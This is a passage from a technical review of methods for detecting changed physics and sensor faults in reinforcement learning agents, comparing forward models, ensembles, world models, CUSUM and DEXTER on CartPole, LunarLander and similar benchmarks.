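Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro concluded that ensembles were best overall, with dropout ahead on Pendulum. Judging by the mean scores, the ensembles' overall lead looks small. On CartPole with a longer pole, they beat DropConnect by 0.003, far less than either method varied from one trial to the next. In Pong, ensembles were clearly ahead for motion blur (0.910 against 0.707 for one setting, in the best trials), but DropConnect was ahead for the weaker levels of noise.

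The choice of test cases matters more than the ranking. The researchers ran the trained agent in every altered version, then tested the detectors only on versions where the agent failed. An agent that drops the pole has usually passed through states that were rare in training, so this selection favours detectors that respond to unusual states. It also excludes every change the policy could handle. In the same year, Danesh and Fern set out to detect changed dynamics while the agent still performed as well as before, and wrote that they knew of no earlier work on that problem.

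The 2021 benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It made altered physics a standard test, but it included no forward models, and its main reported results come from whichever trial scored highest.

### How familiar states hide a fault

Take again the single push to the right from rest, with a pole ten times heavier than in training.

1. The cart is at rest under a motionless, upright pole. This observation is common in training, and its score does not depend on the weight of the pole.
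2. The policy receives the same observation as it would with a normal pole, so it commands the same push. Its entropy is the same too, and so is its value uncertainty, because both are functions of the observation and action alone.
3. The push gives the cart a velocity of 0.160 instead of 0.195. Suppose that clean velocities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The Mahalanobis score for velocity alone is then 0.64, compared with 0.95 for the healthy cart. The changed physics has produced the more ordinary observation.
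4. The policy responds to the new observation and steadies the pole, which brings the cart back to another familiar state.

A change in dynamics can even be completely hidden from a detector that scores one observation at a time. Let x be a machine's deviation from its target, and let the policy command a correction of u = −(4/3)x at each step. The next deviation is x + bu plus Gaussian noise with mean zero, where b is the strength of the motor. With a healthy motor (b = 1), the next deviation is −x/3 plus noise, and with a motor at half strength it is +x/3 plus noise. The spread of x depends on the multiplier only through its square, so it is the same in both cases. Any detector that scores single observations, with or without the command, therefore has an expected AUC of exactly 0.5. The change affects only the order of the observations. A deviation to the right tends to be followed by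 one to the left when the motor is healthy, and by another to the right when it is at half strength.

Most faults fall short of this extreme, but a limit still applies. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that clean and faulty operation assign to any set of observations. If an alarm flags a share q of clean steps, it can flag at most q + δ of the faulty ones. The ROC curve therefore cannot rise above the line q + δ, and the area under that line, capped at 1, gives

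AUC ≤ ½ + δ − δ²/2

With δ = 0.1, the AUC cannot exceed 0.595. More training data or a larger ensemble would not raise this limit, because it comes from the observations.

Capable policies make a small δ plausible. The CartPole policy of Haider and colleagues lost only about 2% of its reward under severe faults. When Charpentier and colleagues added noise to the transitions in their test tasks, all four kinds of agent kept high rewards, provided that they chose each action using a random draw from their epistemic uncertainty. Because reward can stay steady, an operator cannot rely on poor performance to reveal a fault. Steady reward does not prove that the states are familiar, however, since CartPole gives the same reward for an upright pole anywhere on the track.

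Charpentier and colleagues argue that an agent should be more uncertain in environments where it does not generalise. By that standard, its uncertainty should stay low under a fault that the policy handles well, even though a detector of changed dynamics should respond because the physics has changed.

### When a fault leads somewhere new

A policy can correct a disturbance only while its commands have enough effect. One fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* makes the lander's engines repeat an old action and ignore new commands, either some or all of the time, depending on the fault's severity. The craft then drifts into positions and tilts that the policy would normally have prevented. Mittag and colleagues compared scores from the faulty episodes with scores from the same time steps of clean episodes and found an AUC of 0.919 for kernel density estimation and 0.889 for the Mahalanobis distance. Here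 δ is large, and the density detectors do well even though they don't represent what the engines should do.

The same two detectors reached 0.997 and 0.981 on the "regime switch" fault, but this is weak evidence that they can detect changed physics. The fault shifts the recorded observations by up to two standard deviations and widens their spread, which is almost exactly what these detectors measure. The stuck-engine result is better evidence because the researchers applied that fault during the flight and it caused the unusual states.

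Even then, a density detector can pick up the broken engine only indirectly, once the lander reaches unusual states.

Observation-only methods may detect more faults than this argument suggests. Aljaafari and colleagues built *DEEDEE* without a forward model or action input, and report that it matches or beats other recent detectors on standard tests. They conclude that many different anomalies show up in a few simple statistics of the observations. The limit above does not apply to their detector because it scores short windows instead of single observations. In the half-strength motor example, the order of the observations within a window would provide the evidence.

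In their irreversibility study, Mittag and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score for the state and action to a detector that already scored transitions. The added score was meant for cases where an agent reaches unfamiliar states while each transition remains predictable. It had no discernible benefit, which suggests that the transitions in those tests already contained most of the useful information.

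## How does a learned model of the physics reveal a change?

A forward model predicts the next state that each action should produce, so it can reveal a fault even when the fault leaves the agent in familiar states. Detectors that score single observations miss such faults. Researchers train the model on fault-free episodes. During deployment, the detector compares each prediction with the state that follows and uses the size of the error as its score.

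In the earlier example of a single push in CartPole, when the pole is ten times heavier, the cart's velocity differs by 0.035 and the pole's tipping rate by 0.053 from what a perfect model of the original physics would predict. Whether these differences stand out depends on the learned model's usual error. If that error is about 0.001 on clean steps, this one step is enough to detect the change, but if it is about 0.1, the step provides almost no evidence.

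### Randomness and ignorance

The model also makes prediction errors on clean steps. Some come from randomness that no model could have predicted, such as a gust of wind (aleatoric uncertainty), and others come from what the model has not learned (epistemic uncertainty). Either kind raises the scores of clean steps, which tends to lower the AUC.

Randomness can hold back even a perfect model. Take again the machine that keeps correcting its deviation x from a target. A perfect forward model for the healthy motor predicts a next deviation of −x/3, so its clean errors consist only of the noise, with variance σ². At half strength, the machine moves to x/3 plus noise, and the error is 2x/3 plus noise. The variance of x is 9σ²/8, so the variance of the error is (4/9)(9/8)σ² + σ² = 1.5σ². Both errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and the chance that a faulty squared error exceeds a clean one is

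AUC = (2/π) arctan √1.5 ≈ 0.56

A detector that scores single observations has an AUC of exactly 0.5 for this fault, so the forward model adds information. But one noisy step provides little evidence of a change, even if the model has learned the healthy physics perfectly.

Many forward models predict a range of outcomes to allow for randomness. A probabilistic network returns a mean and a variance for each number in the next state, so it can predict a wide spread of outcomes in gusty air and a narrow one in still air. Researchers often train an ensemble of such networks to allow for what the networks haven't learned as well.

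### Predicting sensor readings without the actions

Danesh and Fern predicted each observation from earlier observations, without using the actions. Their main model is a recurrent implicit quantile network. "Recurrent" means that it carries a memory of earlier readings from step to step. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes fall; the median, for example, is the 0.5 quantile. The network takes a share such as 0.3 as an extra input and predicts that quantile of the next sensor reading, so feeding in random shares produces random samples from the predicted distribution.

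The detector uses an ensemble of five models and draws eight samples from each. Its score at time t is the average distance between these 40 samples and the actual observation:

A_t = (1/40) Σᵢ |o_t − ô_t⁽ⁱ⁾|

Here o_t is the observation, ô_t⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th sample, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all readings. The ensemble and the memory both improved detection. On Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a two-link arm upwards, a single model had an average AUC of 81.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the ensemble had 89.0. A version without recurrent memory had 78.3.

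The benchmark has seven tasks: CartPole, LunarLander, Acrobot and four simulated walking or running robots. For each task, Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 clean episodes to train the models. They applied the four sensor faults described earlier, including sensor drift, an error that grows with time. They also applied four dynamics faults, counting wind from the left and wind from the right separately.

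They also varied the prediction horizon, which is the number of steps between the last observation the model receives and the one it predicts. For horizons of 10 or 20 steps, the model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs. Longer horizons clearly helped with sensor drift. A one-step prediction starts from a reading that has almost the same error as the next reading, so the two differ very little, but over 20 steps the error has time to grow. For the other sensor faults, which take full effect at once, a one-step horizon was usually best. It was also slightly better for dynamics faults.

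Dynamics faults were harder to detect than sensor faults. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the quantile networks had an average AUC of 100 for sensor faults and 78 for dynamics faults. Danesh and Fern tested four prediction models in all, including simpler networks and random forests. Averaged over the four models, the AUCs in every task were between 92 and 96 for sensor faults and between 77 and 83 for dynamics faults. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper also gives 86.5 as the Ant average over all eight faults, while the midpoint of 100 and 78 is 89.

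The gap partly reflects how strong the researchers made each fault. In the robot tasks, they raised gravity from 9.8 to at most 10.5. In a simulator with 60 steps per second, that changes the velocity of a falling body by about 0.01 metres per second at each step. A sensor stuck at zero usually differs from its predicted value by far more. The faults that were harder to detect also reduced reward more. Ant's average reward fell from about 3,300 to about 2,200 under each sensor fault, and to between 1,950 and 2,050 under the dynamics faults.

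### Predicting the outcome of each action

Haider and colleagues added the agent's action to the model's input. Their detector, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM), works as follows:

1. Run the frozen policy for 50 clean episodes. Use 90% of the data for training and keep the rest for setting an alarm threshold.
2. Draw five random samples of the training transitions, with replacement, and train one network on each. Every network receives the state and action and returns a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the next state.
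3. At each step of deployment, draw 200 possible next states from each network's Gaussian prediction, which makes 1,000 in all.
4. Calculate the mean squared difference between each sample and the actual next state. The smallest of the 1,000 differences is the score.

For each number s′ in the next state, training minimises

½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term penalises errors heavily when the network predicts a small variance. The first term stops the network from avoiding this penalty by always predicting a large variance.

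Using the closest sample accounts for randomness, which an average distance does not. Suppose the predicted standard deviation of a lander's next velocity is 0.5 in gusty air and 0.01 in still air. The actual velocity equals the predicted mean in gusty air but misses it by 0.4 in still air, which is strong evidence of a fault. The average distance from the samples, the kind of score Danesh and Fern used, is about 0.40 in both cases. PEDM's score is almost zero in gusty air. In still air, even the closest of 1,000 samples is about 0.37 away, so PEDM's score is about 0.14.

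Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the closest-sample rule can fail when there are too many samples, because one of them will land near almost any next state, faulty or not. They did not see this happen with 200 samples per network, and the closest sample's error separated clean from faulty steps better than the mean, median or largest error did.

These are the AUCs for severe faults, which changed body masses, disturbed the actions or pushed on part of the robot:

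| Detector | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours, state only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Nearest neighbours, whole transition | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Recurrent network without actions | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Recurrent network with actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Quantile networks of Danesh and Fern | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

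PEDM's lead is largest on CartPole, where the policy corrected for the faults and kept the cart and pole in familiar states. On HalfCheetah, the faults reduced the policy's reward by 15%, and a nearest-neighbour detector that received only the state did almost as well as PEDM. A forward model is therefore most valuable when the policy corrects for a fault well enough that the states still look familiar.

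The quantile networks' poor results may be partly due to a shortage of data. Haider and colleagues recorded 50 clean episodes per task, compared with 10,000 in the original study. The two methods also have not been properly compared on the original benchmark. Haider and colleagues wrongly say that the benchmark simulates only observation noise, and they report PEDM's results on its four sensor faults but not on its dynamics faults. On sensor drift in CartPole, PEDM had an AUC of only 0.57, which fits the earlier finding that one-step predictions are poor at detecting slow changes.

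### Why disagreement between models is not enough

The variance of an ensemble's predictions is another possible score. Haider and colleagues tried this with the same five networks, using the variance of all 1,000 samples. The AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.49 on CartPole and from 0.89 to 0.48 on Reacher. They suggest that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes in abnormal states.

A more basic reason is that the variance does not depend on what happened next. For an ensemble of M networks, Mittag and colleagues write the disagreement score in their benchmark paper as

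z_t = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖²

where ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the next state predicted by network m and s̄ is the average prediction. The actual next state does not appear in the formula. When the agent pushes a cart with a heavy pole, all five networks may correctly predict the healthy velocity of 0.195. Their disagreement is then close to zero, and it stays there when the cart reaches only 0.160. Disagreement is a function of the current state and action, so the limit on detectors of unfamiliar states applies to it as well.

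The irreversibility study by Mittag and colleagues supports this explanation. One of its faults multiplies every change in the state by a constant and returns the result to the simulator, which alters the dynamics without touching the sensors. The researchers compared each faulty step with the same time step of a clean episode and found these AUCs:

| Detector | LunarLander | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
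| Mahalanobis distance of the state | 0.545 | 0.537 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.536 | 0.587 |
| Prediction error of a single network | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| PEDM | 0.790 | 0.948 |

Disagreement did about as badly as a detector with no model of the dynamics. Comparing a single network's prediction with the outcome worked much better, and PEDM did better still.

A likelihood is a more serious alternative to the closest-sample score because it uses the next state, measuring how probable that state was under the networks' predictions. Haider and colleagues found it almost as good on CartPole (0.95 against 0.96) but worse on HalfCheetah (0.84 against 0.93), where the state contains many more numbers. If a network predicts a standard deviation of 0.001 for one of these numbers, a harmless error of 0.01 is ten standard deviations and adds 50 to the negative log-likelihood. Such large penalties become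 more common as the state contains more numbers.

### What does a conformal guarantee cover?

To build a detector with a guaranteed detection rate, Prashant and colleagues model transitions with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the next state into a short random code, and its decoder rebuilds the next state from that code. Both also receive the current state, so the network learns which next states usually follow it. The network doesn't receive the action, but because the policy is fixed, the current state largely determines it. The score is the error in the rebuilt state.

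Unlike PEDM, this model receives the actual next state as input, so a flexible autoencoder might reconstruct an abnormal next state quite well. Prashant and colleagues prefer reconstruction error because it also rises for transitions that were rare in training, which their broad definition of OOD includes.

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a method that ranks a new score among scores from a calibration set. In its usual form, it limits false alarms. If the threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, about 5% of new clean steps will exceed it, whatever the distribution of the scores. This requires the new clean steps to be exchangeable with the calibration steps, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Steps from one episode resemble their neighbours, so they are not strictly exchangeable.

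Prashant and colleagues instead promise to limit misses. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train five autoencoders on clean transitions, and collect their reconstruction errors on further clean transitions.
2. Sort all these errors from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the share δ of the way up the list. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile.
3. Flag a new transition if all five autoencoders give errors at or above the threshold.

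They state, but do not prove, that this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, or 95% in the example. Clean data alone cannot support the claim, because they don't show how large the errors will be under a fault. The claim also needs the assumption that errors on OOD steps are at least as likely as clean errors to exceed the threshold. A fault that makes transitions more predictable, such as one that freezes the robot in place, could violate this assumption.

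Even with that assumption, the stated rate holds only for a single autoencoder. The detector misses a fault if any one of the five errors falls below the threshold. Each has a 5% chance of doing so on average, so the detector could miss up to 25% of OOD steps. The guaranteed detection rate is then 1 − 5δ, or 75%. Restoring it to 95% would require δ = 0.01.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. With δ = 0.05, a single autoencoder would flag about 95% of clean steps, and five would flag between 75% and 95%, depending on how closely their errors agree. A detector that flagged a random 95% of steps would also catch 95% of faulty ones. Prashant and colleagues concede that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use the ensemble to reduce it. The detector's usefulness therefore depends on how well its scores separate OOD steps from clean ones.

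The AUC does measure this and does not depend on δ. Across altered physics and disturbed actions, the new detector had an AUC of 0.76 on LunarLander (compared with 0.65 for PEDM), 0.81 on Ant (0.80), 0.73 on Pendulum (0.71) and 0.75 on CartPole (0.69). The 17% improvement that Prashant and colleagues report is relative, and equals about 0.11 in AUC on LunarLander. For altered physical parameters alone, the two detectors were almost level on Ant (0.860 and 0.853) and Pendulum (0.696 and 0.700).

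PEDM's AUC on CartPole is much lower here than the 0.96 that Haider and colleagues reported, but the tests differ. Prashant and colleagues drew the altered parameters at random from wide ranges. Gravity, for example, was 10 in training and was drawn from between 0.1 and 50 for the altered episodes. Some draws must have been close to the training value, and those episodes would be hard for any detector to recognise as changed.

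### Predicting forwards and backwards

A large prediction error can mean that the physics have changed or just that the step was hard to predict, for example because a robot's foot hit the ground. Mittag and colleagues designed Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI) to separate these cases. It uses two small networks. The forward network predicts the change in state from s and a, and the reverse network starts from the next state s′ and the same action and predicts the step back to s. ACTI compares how probable the transition is in each direction:

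i_t = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

Here q_f and q_r are the probability densities from the forward and reverse networks. If a foot strike is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out, leaving a signal specific to abnormal transitions.

The next stage, calibration, compares i_t with its usual value at the same time step:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) come from clean episodes and vary with t because prediction errors often follow a regular pattern over an episode. Suppose the clean values of i_t have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 while a lander is descending, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 around touchdown. A value of 5 then gives z = 8 during the descent, but only 0.5 at touchdown. The formula uses the absolute difference because faults can raise or lower i_t. In the video game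 Breakout, the absolute version had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.49 for the signed version and 0.55 for its negative. ACTI averages z_t over the last 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. ACTI had the highest average AUC, at 0.958. PEDM had 0.917, and the single network that used plain prediction error as its score had 0.911. But these averages mostly concern sensor faults. Only four faults met the study's entry conditions in every environment, and three of them alter the recorded observations of a finished episode. Only the fourth, a stuck motor, changes how the environment responds to commands. When the researchers scaled the changes in state on LunarLander, ACTI's lead over PEDM was small (0.805 against 0.790).

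The backward prediction turned out to be unnecessary. ACTI-Forward uses only −log q_f but has the same network size, calibration and averaging as ACTI. Its average AUC was 0.002 higher than ACTI's, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also had a slightly better AUPR and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. A version that used only the reverse network did about as well. Mittag and colleagues suggest that calibration had already removed much of the shared difficulty that comparing the two predictions was meant to cancel. They also note that both networks learn from the same transitions, so their errors may be closely related. They recommend ACTI-Forward.

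ACTI-Forward estimates a single covariance matrix Σ_f from clean prediction errors. Apart from a constant, −log q_f is therefore ½ eᵀ Σ_f⁻¹ e, where e is the prediction error. This is half the Mahalanobis distance from the previous section, applied to the error instead of the observation. Because Σ_f is the same at every step, the networks cannot turn a harmless error into a huge score by predicting an unrealistically small variance for that step.

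### How much does the action add?

Mittag and colleagues removed the action from both of ACTI's networks to test how much it helps. The average AUC fell by 0.010 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.011), and alarms came about six steps later. Including the action therefore gives a consistent but small gain.

A model can detect a changed response to actions without receiving the action as an input, provided the policy nearly always chooses the same action in a given state. If a policy almost always pushes right from a certain state, for example, the model can learn what normally follows that state without being given the push. The policies in the study were this consistent, and those with a fixed set of actions acted at random on only 5% of steps. The action becomes informative when the policy might do several different things in the same state. A model without it must then allow for all their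 outcomes, and a faulty outcome of one action can look like a healthy outcome of another.

Haider and colleagues found larger gains in some tasks. With severe faults, giving the recurrent network the actions raised its AUC by 0.09 on CartPole and Pusher and by 0.02 on Reacher, but did not raise it on HalfCheetah. Their tests compare steps before and after the fault begins, which can exaggerate the benefit. In a pilot of the irreversibility study with one policy, this comparison made the gain appear to be 0.09 instead of 0.010. The best current estimate for policies that behave predictably is therefore 0.010. The gain could be larger for a policy that often varies its actions, but Mittag and colleagues did not test one.

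Even without actions, the two networks still checked whether s′ was a normal successor to s, so a small gain from adding the action does not mean that the forward model itself adds little.

### Predicting images

Camera images are a harder input for a forward model because each contains thousands of pixels, many irrelevant to the task, and a slight movement can change a large number of them. A world model avoids this problem by compressing each image into a short code and predicting the next code. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built a detector on DreamerV2, an agent that learns its policy inside such a model.

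DreamerV2 keeps a memory h of earlier images and actions. At each step it makes two estimates of the code z: a prediction p(z | h) from the memory alone, and an updated estimate p(z | h, x) that also uses the new image x. The detector's score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

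The divergence score is a prediction error measured in codes instead of pixels, and it is zero if the image leaves the prediction unchanged. Suppose there are only two possible codes, and the first has a probability of 0.1 based on the memory alone. If the image raises this to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also wanted an alarm rule with no threshold to tune. They run the model again with an empty memory h₀ and raise the alarm if the score exceeds

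KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

This quantity measures how much closer an estimate from the image alone is to the full estimate than a blank guess is. In a well-trained model, the score should stay below this quantity on clean steps, and the researchers found that it usually did. They calculated the AUC from the score alone, so the AUC does not measure how well the alarm rule works.

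The researchers tested several changes in physics, along with changes in appearance. They compared the KL score with the difference in pixels between predicted and updated images, and with the quantile networks of Danesh and Fern:

| Task and change | KL score | Pixel difference | Quantile networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (Atari), gravity | 0.949 | 0.882 | 0.390 |
| Walker, lower friction | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.700 |
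| Walker, higher friction | at least 0.99 | 0.962 | 0.722 |
| Humanoid, lower friction | 0.748 | 0.853 | 0.549 |
| Humanoid, higher friction | 0.845 | 0.822 | 0.480 |
| CartPole, lower damping | 0.784 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| CartPole, higher damping | 0.770 | 0.448 | 0.520 |
| Quadruped, lower damping | 0.512 | 0.448 | 0.426 |
| Quadruped, higher damping | 0.507 | 0.415 | 0.489 |

The KL score was best in eight of the nine cases. But Danesh and Fern had designed their networks for at most 28 sensor readings, so the comparison probably overstates the world model's advantage. The KL score's AUC ranged from near-perfect for the walker's friction to near-chance for the quadruped's damping, the resistance in its joints. The AUCs do not show whether the altered damping barely affected the robot's visible movements or the world model failed to capture the difference.

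In another test by Zollicoffer and colleagues, the detector raised false alarms because the agent had seen too little of its environment. The agent had learned to walk through a small grid world from the left side of a door to a goal on the right, so it almost never saw the back of the door. When it later saw the door from that side, the detector flagged the view as new, although the view had always been possible. In a test where the real change was a disabled goal, the detector was right 49% of the time. Training an agent from both sides of the door raised this to 91%. Clean data from a skilled policy cover only the situations that the policy visits, and the agent may end up in other situations for reasons besides a fault.

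*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a world model to predict several future states and rewards. The detector averages the prediction errors over the whole horizon and raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold. The method assumes that the policy is also uncertain wherever the world model is wrong. This assumption does not always hold. On CartPole, PEDM's prediction errors clearly revealed severe faults that barely reduced the policy's reward.

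Changes are harder to detect when an agent keeps learning after deployment, because its prediction errors also change as the model improves. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) tested a detector for this case using DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, on a simulated walker with body measurements instead of images as input. Yang first tried the KL divergence on each new transition but found it too weak and noisy to trigger an alarm reliably. The final detector tracks the model's training loss, compares it with recent values and adds up sustained increases. After gravity doubled, it raised the alarm within 200 to 1,000 frames in all three runs, with no earlier false alarms. The detector received one value every 100 frames, so the delay was about two to ten readings. All three runs started from the same trained agent, so they do not show how much the delay would vary between agents.

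## What is gained by scoring several time steps together?

A single prediction error is often weak evidence. With the half-strength motor described earlier, even a perfect forward model had an AUC of only 0.56. But most faults last for many steps, so a detector can combine evidence from several steps, most simply by averaging the most recent scores.

### How much averaging can help

Suppose a fault raises a detector's average score by half a standard deviation, 0.5σ. Under the Gaussian model used earlier, the AUC for single steps is about 0.64. If the scores are independent, the mean of w scores has the same shift but a standard deviation of only σ/√w, so

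AUC = Φ(0.5√w / √2)

For 20 steps this gives 0.94. But consecutive errors are seldom independent. When a lander enters a region where the forward model is poor, for instance, many errors in a row are large, and averaging them does not cancel the excess. The table shows the AUC when neighbouring scores have a correlation of ρ, scores two steps apart have a correlation of ρ², and so on:

| Steps averaged | Independent | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
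|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

With a correlation of 0.9, 20 steps provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

The AUCs of 0.64 and 0.94 are for the same fault and the same forward model. The 0.64 is the chance that one faulty step has a higher score than one clean step, while the 0.94 is the chance that the average score of 20 faulty steps is higher than that of 20 clean ones. If one study averages its scores and another does not, a gap of this size between their AUCs doesn't necessarily mean that one has a better model.

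Averaging also delays the response. On the first faulty step, 19 of the 20 scores in the window are still clean, so the average rises by only 0.025σ. If the scores are independent, the AUC at that step is 0.53, compared with 0.64 for the latest score alone. The average has the higher AUC only from the fifth faulty step onwards.

### Keeping a running total

A fixed window has to be long enough for weak faults and short enough for strong ones. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids choosing a length by keeping a running total that returns to zero when the evidence fades. *The CUSUM algorithm* (2014), a review of the method, credits Page with proposing it in 1954. In its one-sided form, the total after step t is

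S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the latest score, measured in standard deviations above its clean average, and k is a small allowance called the slack. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Below is a short run with k = 0.5 and h = 3, in which a fault begins at step 5:

| Step | z | z − k | Total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
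| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 (onset) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.7 |

The alarm sounds at step 9, four steps after onset. None of the scores from the faulty steps stands out on its own, and two are lower than the clean score at step 3.

The slack stops the total from growing on clean data by pulling it back towards zero. Clean scores average zero, but without slack the total would still rise by chance, reaching about 16 on average after 400 independent clean steps. A slack of 0.5 prevents this, but a fault must then raise the scores by more than 0.5 on average before the total climbs steadily.

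CUSUM comes from sequential testing, which means collecting data one item at a time and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Aljaafari and colleagues trace it to a test Wald published in 1945, which adds up the evidence for one hypothesis over another and stops at an upper or a lower limit. CUSUM restarts the total from zero instead of stopping at a lower limit, because a machine that is healthy now may still fail later.

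Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, apply this theory to an agent whose environment changes. Suppose the transition function is p₀ before the change and p₁ after it. Leaving out the reward, which they also include, the evidence from one step is

L_t = log [p₁(s′ | s, a) / p₀(s′ | s, a)]

and the total is W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + L_t). On average, L_t is negative before the change and positive after it. A threshold of |log α| keeps the average time between false alarms to at least 1/α steps. For small α, the expected delay is then about |log α| / D, where D is the KL divergence between p₁ and p₀, and no other method with the same false-alarm limit has a shorter worst-case delay.

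If the scores are Gaussian and a fault raises them by δ standard deviations, L_t equals δ(z_t − δ/2). The ideal slack is therefore half the expected shift, or 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. D is δ²/2, so halving the shift makes the delay four times longer. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the expected delay is about 5 steps for a shift of two standard deviations, 18 for one standard deviation and 74 for half a standard deviation.

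These guarantees require independent evidence and a known p₁, but the operator of a deployed agent rarely knows what the next fault will look like. Practical detectors therefore use a standardised score and a fixed slack. For the walker whose gravity doubled, Yang used a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 8. A steady rise of one standard deviation would take about 16 readings to trigger that alarm. The detector took only about two to ten, so the rise must have been larger. Yang standardised each reading against roughly the previous 100, and this moving baseline could absorb a slow fault.

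Adding up a score over several time steps does not help if the score does not respond to the fault. The CUSUM detector in the irreversibility study by Mittag and colleagues adds up how far each number in the state lies from its clean average, with no forward model. When the researchers scaled the changes in state on Acrobot, it had an AUC of 0.414, compared with 0.948 for PEDM, the ensemble of forward models. In Mittag and colleagues' benchmark paper, its AUC averaged 0.495 over nine faults on LunarLander. It did not have the highest AUC even on the gradually strengthening fault, which the researchers had expected it to be well suited to detect.

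### DEXTER and correlated noise

An average or a running total treats every high score alike, whatever the order of the readings. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that real faults often leave a pattern over time. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, causes the same error in one image after another. They built a detector called DEXTER to look for such patterns:

1. Take the last ten observations and separate them into one short series for each number in the state.
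2. Calculate a large set of features for each series, such as its median, its number of peaks and how strongly each value resembles earlier ones. Aljaafari and colleagues put the number of features at 794.
3. Score each set of features with an isolation forest, fitted to fault-free windows of the same number.
4. Average the scores over all the numbers in the state.

An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is alone. Unusual points need fewer splits, so they receive higher scores. DEXTER uses neither the actions nor a forward model. Its separate forests also cannot detect that two numbers have stopped moving together if each number still looks normal alone.

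The researchers also designed three tests in which only the pattern of the noise changes. They first trained each agent with independent noise. At a random step in each test episode, they switched to noise that depends on its own past:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t or Y_t = φY_{t−2} + ε_t

In the illustrations, φ is 0.95, so each noise value carries over much of the value from one or two steps earlier. The overall size of the noise is held constant. In ARTS, the agent receives only noise. In ARNO, noise corrupts the observations, which is a sensor fault. In ARNS, noise shifts the state just before each transition, which alters the dynamics.

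ARTS shows why one-step prediction can fail. After training on independent noise, a good forward model predicts the same spread of values at every step. Correlated noise of the same size has that same spread at each step, so the distribution of errors doesn't change and the expected AUC is 0.5. PEDM's AUCs were 0.51 and 0.50, while DEXTER's were 0.89 and 0.83.

The researchers added a CUSUM alarm to both detectors, giving DEXTER+C and PEDM+C. They also tested on the five action and physics faults from Haider and colleagues. The figures below average the published results for each group. An episode with no alarm counts as the maximum episode length, about 200 steps.

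| Test | DEXTER AUC | PEDM AUC | DEXTER+C delay | PEDM+C delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARNO, CartPole | 0.88 | 0.57 | 17 | 146 |
| ARNO, Acrobot | 0.88 | 0.53 | 20 | 165 |
| ARNO, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.67 | 79 | 109 |
| ARNS, CartPole | 0.79 | 0.62 | 26 | 58 |
| ARNS, Reacher | 0.60 | 0.52 | 136 | 197 |
| Minor faults, CartPole | 0.75 | 0.65 | 45 | 142 |
| Minor faults, Reacher | 0.73 | 0.64 | 50 | 200 |
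| Severe faults, CartPole | 0.62 | 0.96 | 85 | 2 |
| Severe faults, Reacher | 0.68 | 0.89 | 71 | 169 |

The results clearly favor DEXTER for detecting correlated noise, while they favor PEDM for ranking steps under severe action and physics faults. On CartPole, PEDM+C raised an alarm for severe faults within about two steps. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both kinds of detector together, which fits these results.

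The figures for minor faults are much less convincing. DEXTER did better on faults that change a quantity by 1% than on severe versions of the same faults, and on CartPole its five AUCs for minor faults all fell between 0.72 and 0.76. This pattern would arise if its scores changed over the course of every episode, with or without a fault. The paper also reports the larger of the AUC and 1 − AUC, so a detector gets the same credit whether its scores rise or fall after onset, although an operator could not choose the direction this way.

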